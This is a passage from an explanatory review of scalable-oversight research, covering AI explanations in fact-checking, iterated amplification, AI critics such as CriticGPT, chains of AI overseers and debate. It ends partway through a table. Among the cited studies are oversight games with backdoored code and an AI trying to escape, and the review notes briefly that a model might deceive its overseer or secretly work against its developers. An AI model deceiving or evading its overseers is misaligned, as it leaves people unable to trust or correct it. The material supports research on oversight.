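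Si and colleagues divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT had the same passages when it wrote its explanations.

Without help, people were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. People took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people could have done slightly better by copying them.

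The averages also don't show what happened when ChatGPT was wrong. The table divides the claims by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was correct, and it uses the same division for groups that never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
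| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew too little about the topic to disagree. People most often caught the error by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then named the place in Massachusetts where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried.

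People took slightly longer with both the passages and the explanation than with the passages alone, and the improvement from 35% to 43% could be due to chance. Explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people lost much of the benefit of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. They often chose whichever side sounded stronger, and ChatGPT could invent facts for the wrong side. For example, it supported a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers by repeating that he ranked third, when he ranked fifth.

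Whether passages or explanations are better depends on how often the AI is right. If we take the table's figures at face value, people are more accurate overall with explanations once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would catch only 35% of its errors with explanations, compared with 54% with passages. An evaluator whose job is to find the AI's mistakes should therefore prefer passages, even though they make her less accurate overall.

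### Newer experiments with people

A more recent experiment found a similar problem with explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check details that an AI had apparently extracted from science news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third got an AI-written explanation.

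People with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. People with explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong details. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Irons and colleagues think the full article may be safer for more complex details.

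*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had a more encouraging result. In the study, 208 online workers saw an AI's verdict on a claim, its level of certainty and two documents they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All the workers then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In every group, people rated the documents as the most useful information. Those who saw explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed weak.

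*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises this experiment, adds that the explanations did not make people rely more on wrong verdicts. This does not necessarily conflict with Si and colleagues' result, because in the newer experiment people who got no explanation still saw the AI's verdict and could over-rely on it too. Everyone could also consult the documents.

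Sources are often harder to reach in ordinary use. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI answers came with links to outside pages. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, but they clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of the sources may have influenced people more than what the pages said. They left the names out of their own experiment, and people tried to guess each source's reliability from the text.

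## Splitting the question into parts: iterated amplification and book summaries

Sources are most useful when somebody has already written down the answer. Suppose a city is choosing between a tram line and a bus line, and an AI system claims the tram would cost less over 30 years. No document can confirm this, because nobody has built either line. But the claim depends on the answers to smaller questions, such as how much similar tram lines cost to build, and an evaluator may be able to check those answers.

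*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduces iterated amplification, a training method based on this idea. The method is designed for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two transit systems.

### How the training works

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a simple notation. Call the person H and the model after *n* rounds of training Mₙ. Amp(Mₙ) stands for the person answering a question with access to the model. Each round has two steps:

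1. **Amplification.** H receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of Mₙ, and combines their replies into an answer.
2. **Distillation.** Developers train Mₙ₊₁ to give the same answer as Amp(Mₙ), but directly, without the subquestions.

The first model, M₀, answers at random, so H can only answer questions she could answer alone. M₁ learns to copy these answers. With M₁'s help, H can answer questions that split into simple ones, and M₂ learns to copy those answers. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of a huge team of people, each handling one small part.

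Asking a person to do this for every training example would take too long, so Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies. This model produces most of the examples. Training never uses an answer key, and the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the replies.

Evans and colleagues propose a version for judging truth, called bootstrapping. It follows the same two steps, but H judges statements instead of answering questions.

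### One claim, two levels

The tram claim shows what the person checks. She asks what each line would cost to build and to run, and copies of the model give her these invented figures:

| | Tram | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $400 million | $150 million |
| Running costs per year | $8 million | $18 million |
| Total over 30 years | $640 million | $690 million |

At this level, she checks whether these are the right costs to compare and whether the sums are correct. She does not check the $400 million. The model learned to answer such questions in an earlier round, from a person who had split them further:

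- How long is the line? (16 kilometres)
- What did comparable lines cost per kilometre? ($25 million)
- Does this line need anything expensive that the others did not, such as a tunnel? (No)

At the lower level, the person checks whether the other lines are comparable and multiplies 16 by 25. She can also look up the length in the plans and the costs in published accounts.

Nobody checks the whole argument, so a missing question can go unnoticed. In this case, nobody asked about interest. The city would pay most of the tram's cost at the start and most of the bus's cost later. At 3% interest, 30 years of running costs have a present value of about 19.6 times one year's costs. With interest included, the tram costs about $557 million and the bus about $503 million, so the AI's claim is wrong even though every reply in the table was right. Christiano and colleagues include the trade-off between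 immediate and distant costs in their list of subquestions, but a less careful evaluator could easily leave it out.

### A first test on puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to find where an item will be after, for example, 20 moves. The program splits this into two questions. The first is where the item will be after ten moves, and the second is where ten more moves would take it from there.

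The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. This is good evidence that the training loop can work without being given correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is not evidence that people can split up interesting real-world questions.

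### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tried splitting on a task that people do find hard to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Their raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book, over 50 times as long as they took to judge or write one small summary.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. This usually took three rounds of combining. At each step, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

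Human raters either wrote a summary for a single step or chose the better of two AI summaries, and OpenAI trained the model on both kinds of data. The raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of AI summaries at higher levels. A rater could therefore judge a summary fully accurate when it faithfully repeated errors from the summaries below it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the original text, but chose the simpler design partly because their models could read only short inputs.

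This was only part of iterated amplification, because the program always split books in the same way and OpenAI did not train a final model to summarise a whole book in one step.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the AI's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of those from the best model scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The full-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because they contained the errors of every level below.

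Some errors began when the model summarized individual passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal because it couldn't see the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that he wants a dance. The most common complaint about the finished summaries was that the model confused characters and got their relationships wrong. Wu and colleagues think joining summaries together probably made this worse. Many summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

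The higher levels were also harder to supervise. Raters agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on all levels of the book produced no better results than training on just the opening section and its first combined summary. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

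In a small side experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the model a specific question about the book at every step, instead of asking for a general summary. By their own judgement, the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. This suggests that asking the question from the start helps, because the model is then less likely to lose a detail at the first step that matters later.

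### What has to be true for this to work

Iterated amplification rests on four assumptions:

- People can split hard questions into easier ones.
- They can check each part without seeing the rest.
- Small errors do not build up until they spoil the final answer.
- The new model is nearly as accurate as the assisted person it imitates.

Novels are a problem for the first assumption because love or resentment may build up through details across many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Christiano and colleagues answer that splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one, the next model can learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so that later ones use earlier results. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method of this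 kind, in which the model labels each subproblem and lists the other solutions it needs. The model must be able to identify these dependencies, so the method would not help a reader who does not yet know that a glance in chapter two was important.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that even when the parts of a question are checked separately, some will still be matters of judgement. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers. One subquestion might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the conclusion. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper describes how far this holds for alignment research as an open question.

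Training also loses some accuracy. On the algorithmic puzzles, the model was always slightly less accurate than the assisted program it imitated, and the researchers could measure the loss only because they knew the right answers. Wu and colleagues also point out that each new model has to work with summaries unlike the ones in its training data, because a different model wrote those. They found that more training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up, so developers can partly make up for this mismatch by getting the simple steps right first.

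### How errors build up

Suppose a person splits a question into five parts, and other people split each part into five again, and then once more. This gives 125 questions at the bottom. If the model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all 125 answers are right is

0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28.

The people also have to combine the answers, which takes 31 more steps. If each of those also goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance of no error anywhere falls to about 21%.

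A single wrong answer does not always change the overall conclusion. In the tram example, if we ignore interest, the construction estimate could be almost $50 million too low and the tram would still be cheaper. But it can when, for example, an argument depends on every step being right.

If a second check of the 125 answers corrects 80% of the errors and introduces no new ones, the error rate drops to 0.2%, and the chance that all the answers are right rises to 78%. Another way to reduce errors is to get three answers to each question and take the majority. If the errors in the three answers are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that all 125 majority answers are right is about 96%.

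Much of this benefit disappears if the errors are shared. Suppose that all three answers are wrong in the same way on 0.5% of the questions, and that on the rest, each answer is independently wrong 0.5% of the time. Each answer is still wrong about 1% of the time, but the chance that all 125 majority answers are right is only 53%. If the errors are always shared, the chance stays at 28%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how well voting can work under good conditions. Its system, MAKER, made no mistakes in solving a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), MAKER treated every move as a separate task and collected answers until one was ahead by a set number of votes. If the required lead is three votes, answers are right 99% of the time, and there is one competing wrong answer, independent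 voting would choose wrongly about once in 970,000 times.

This puzzle suits the method because it divides into small moves that a model can usually get right, though a few moves needed notably more votes than the rest. Gains can be much smaller on other problems. In *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026) had small models split maths problems into steps when the problems looked hard enough, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

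### A panel of AI evaluators

Evans and colleagues also discuss a simpler way to reduce errors. Developers could train AI systems to imitate human evaluators and combine many of them into a panel, or *ensemble*. Different companies would build the members separately, with different architectures, objectives and training data. Each member would have biases, but many of these biases would cancel out if they were independent and the members did not collude. People could correct the remaining biases and judge the statements still too hard for the panel.

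Evans and colleagues are unsure how far such a panel could surpass human evaluators, since each member only imitates a human evaluator. They think bootstrapping is more scalable, because in each round the model imitates a person who has better help than before.

Considerable evidence now suggests that different models' errors are not independent. Kim and colleagues found that models share wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

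If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their predictions reduces the variance of the error by about 15%. If the errors were independent, it would fall by 67%. Averaging more models with the same correlation could never reduce it by more than 23%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, so combining them cancelled out much of this variation. But the averages were wrong too, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which suggests that choosing models from different developers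 may not be enough to make a panel independent.

### Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

Bootstrapping also requires each assisted overseer to supervise a more capable successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed if each oversaw a stronger model, which then became the next overseer.

They first tested single steps, using four games between an overseer and one or more opponents. In Debate, two models argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and the overseer had to choose the right one without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looked for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Mafia, a group of players tried to identify the secret enemy among them. In Wargames, the overseer tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

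Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for how well it played each role. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. The researchers compared each model's ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, which they used as a measure of general ability.

They used the trends in these ratings to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more generally capable than the first overseer. The calculation allows for intermediate models and uses the number of steps that gives the best result.

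| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win those games. Success generally fell as the gap grew, and for Debate it levelled off at around 50%, a poor result for a method that needs to tell true answers from false ones. We can also learn little from it about iterated amplification. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing experiments on oversight methods, particularly debate, do not generalise to other methods.

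The calculation does show when intermediate steps are useful. Suppose the gap is 800 points, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Overseeing the strongest model directly would succeed 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76% of the time, and the whole chain

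0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33.

So the chain does better than a single step but still fails two times out of three. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable opponent, adding steps would only make the chain fail more often.

Engels and colleagues did not run any complete chains. The models they tested were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that an error at one step could make later errors more or less likely. For example, a model that deceived its overseer would itself become the overseer in the next step.

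## Showing the evaluator an AI-written critique

In the tram example, every figure in the table was right, but the comparison left out interest. An AI system that read the comparison could have written a one-line critique: "These totals ignore interest." The evaluator could then confirm the omission and redo the sum without having to find the problem herself.

An evaluator should approve an answer only if every important part of it is right, so one serious error is enough to reject it, and a good critique shows her where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir". An AI critic pointed out that someone could get past this check by giving another folder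 a similar name. Even a person who would never have thought of this trick can see that "/safedir-old" also starts with "/safedir".

An evaluator learns much less when a critique turns out to be wrong than when it is right. She can dismiss the objection, but the answer may still have flaws that the critic missed.

Critiques about omissions are harder to check. An evaluator can easily confirm that a summary leaves something out, but every summary leaves out most of the text, so she has to judge whether this detail belonged in it. In the tram example, she could calculate how much the missing interest mattered, but if the critique were that the comparison ignores street noise, she couldn't calculate how much weight to give it. Some critiques are also no easier to check than the answer itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the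 example of a plan to solve climate change, where checking the plan may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions.

AI systems seem to be less reliable on such points too. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models on engineering requirements, which are statements of what a product must do. The models almost never called a correct requirement incorrect, but on average they called about 13% of complete requirements incomplete and about 14% of necessary ones unnecessary.

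### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary says that a story about a king takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game.

In the main experiment, people read summaries of texts of up to about 3,000 words and listed as many flaws as they could find. Some of them also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the AI's summaries, compared with 54% for people without critiques, and rated the AI's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

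People who list more flaws may be accepting bad critiques rather than judging better. To test for this, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with AI-written critiques. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted evaluators', so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

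Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. Across the whole experiment, most of the additional flaws they found were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary left something out. The task was also fairly easy, since people needed ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues had no objective standard for a good summary, and they acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look like a good critique of a poor one.

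### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect more flaws than it stated. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways:

- The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
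- The model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one.

If the estimates lead to better answers than the critiques do, the model has some information about flaws that its critiques leave out. The estimates did work better for summaries, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. They also worked better for a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

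Some of this information may be impossible to turn into a critique. For example, the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without having found anything wrong with this one. Developers could also show the evaluator the model's estimate, but she would have to take it on trust.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a two-stage method for training a critic to tell good answers from bad ones and to give useful feedback. It reports improvements in both abilities on maths problems.

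### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that looked for errors in code. McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on code written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could reward critiques that caught it. With ordinary code, a rater may not notice that a critique has missed something important.

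The researchers compared CriticGPT with experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what wrote them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

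The bugs that matter most for oversight are natural errors that people overlook, and neither set represents them. The planted bugs were hard to find but artificial, and a human rater had already caught each of the natural ones. The code was also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing the best, with a bonus for length. They did not know which balance would help raters most.

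They also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams wrote much more complete critiques than contractors alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes.

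In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people re-rated the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, this happened only 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

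### When most alarms are false

A critic can be right about most answers and still be wrong most of the time when it reports a flaw. Suppose that 10% of answers are flawed, and that a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. The share of flagged answers that are flawed is

80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

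The flags are still informative. A flagged answer is about three times as likely to be flawed as an average one, and fewer than 3% of the unflagged answers are flawed. But an evaluator who rejects every flagged answer will judge only 800 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 900 if she ignored the critic and approved everything.

So she has to check the critiques. Suppose she confirms 90% of the real flaws that the critic reports and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. She then rejects 72 flawed answers and 18 sound ones, and judges 954 answers correctly in total. If she can dismiss only half of the false alarms, because the invented flaws sound plausible, she judges 882 correctly, which is again worse than approving everything. She might accept the lower total if approving a flawed answer does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

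False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rarer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that check the products of MagicSchool, an education company. Once real failures became rare, a 1% false-alarm rate was enough to overwhelm the staff who reviewed the flags. If one answer in 1,000 is flawed, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every real flaw, even if the evaluator catches every flaw.

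Some systems have the opposite problem. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, some with a mistaken premise. The models wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests, but they missed about half of the flawed ones. If 10% of requests were flawed, about 91% of the models' objections would be justified, but a user who relied on them would still miss about half of the flaws.

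The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of flaw alleged. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed scientific papers that had no planted errors. A panel judged 3% of their general objections clearly false, compared with 30% of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers. This may be partly because mathematical objections are specific enough to be proved wrong.

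Researchers can also overestimate how many flaws a critic invents. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges flagged some answers that had avoided a planted falsehood, which looked like false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of these cases, the judges had caught a different, real error in 22, and the other three were not clearly false alarms.

### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic can help a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, whereas in many other debate experiments researchers assign each side a position to defend. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer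 argued without a critic.

The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The test set had 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Answers to both kinds of problem can be checked automatically. Some judges were far weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

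Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' verdicts by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can reward a judge for approving everything. They first calculated a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts. For the verdict "incorrect", it is

F1 = 2*r* / (2*r* + *w* + *m*),

where *r* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *w* is the number of right answers it rejects, and *m* is the number of wrong answers it approves. The F1 for "correct" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

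In the example with 1,000 answers, an evaluator who approves everything has 90% accuracy. Her F1 is 0.95 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is only 0.47. If she rejects every flagged answer, her accuracy falls to 80%, but her macro-F1 rises to 0.66 because she now catches most of the flawed answers.

The table shows how much the critic changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer for itself, according to a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

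| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
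| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depended partly on the instructions to the judge. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers stayed about the same. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

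Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions:

- The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge checks what the critic says instead of taking it on trust.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, any advantage the critic had over the judge could have been due to chance, and the judge did less checking once there was a critic, often only summarising what the critic had said. The strong model was better at checking answers than at solving the problems in all five pairings, so this advantage, a common argument for using critics, does not predict when they will help.

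The evidence for the two conditions is limited, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They tested only five pairings, and since both conditions failed in the same two, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdicts would have worked about as well. And because they never told a critic to argue for a verdict other than its own, the results don't show how well a judge would resist a misleading critic.

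Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later arguments, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit there. For judging answers like these, one independent critique may therefore substitute for a full debate while using less computation. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal, but they have not tested this.

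### Which answers should people check?

People can't check every critique, so it would help to know which answers need their attention. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was its most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict.

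The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved the average rater's accuracy: showing the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

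Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its reasoning and evidence. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than raters who had no help. Si and colleagues also found that convincing explanations mislead people when the AI is wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided this problem but did not make raters more accurate. The raters had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some of them ignored it.

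Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with the search results, the quotations and a majority vote among the raters. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, raters without help had become much more accurate, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

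Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would see under this scheme. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

Showing every rater the same AI critique can also make their errors less independent. In a very small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people see the same real problems, or drawn their attention to whatever the AI emphasized.

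It is also unclear how well the Google DeepMind method works on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with GPT-5-mini and over 420 online workers, on questions about facts, specialised knowledge, long texts and deception. Combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was too small to tell whether this gain was real. The workers were right and the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, although experts might have done better.

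Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right, but did not raise it significantly when the first choice was wrong. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so people couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

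## Debate about a story the judge has not read

An AI critic can invent a flaw, and an evaluator who knows little about the subject may believe it. She could ask a second AI system what is wrong with the critique, but its reply might be wrong too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning this exchange into a game:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
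2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.

One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by leaving the other's false statement unchallenged. Developers would train an AI system by having it debate itself many times. Afterwards it could answer questions without a debate, because it would have learned to give answers it could defend.

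Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or summer temperatures, but if one of those points could have won the debate for Alaska, Alice should have raised it. The judge can therefore learn something about all the other arguments from hearing this one. In the same way, an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and get some idea of who is better, without understanding the moves.

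The proposal rests on the premise that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues tested the idea informally with a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Two people described the photo, and each could reveal one pixel. If Alice truthfully says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might claim it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice can then point out that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob has to lie about those pixels too. The honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues stress that the premise has to be tested in each setting, since people might stick to what they already believed or not understand the debate.

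### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

An arithmetic example shows most clearly why a liar should lose. Suppose a judge wants to know the sum of 1,024 numbers but only has time to look up one of them. Alice correctly says the sum is 51,200, and Bob says it is 51,300.

In each round, both debaters state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that each debater's two sums add up to the total that debater has already claimed. Because the totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half, and they continue with a half where they disagree.

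| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's two sums | Bob's two sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 25,400 + 25,800 | 25,400 + 25,900 |
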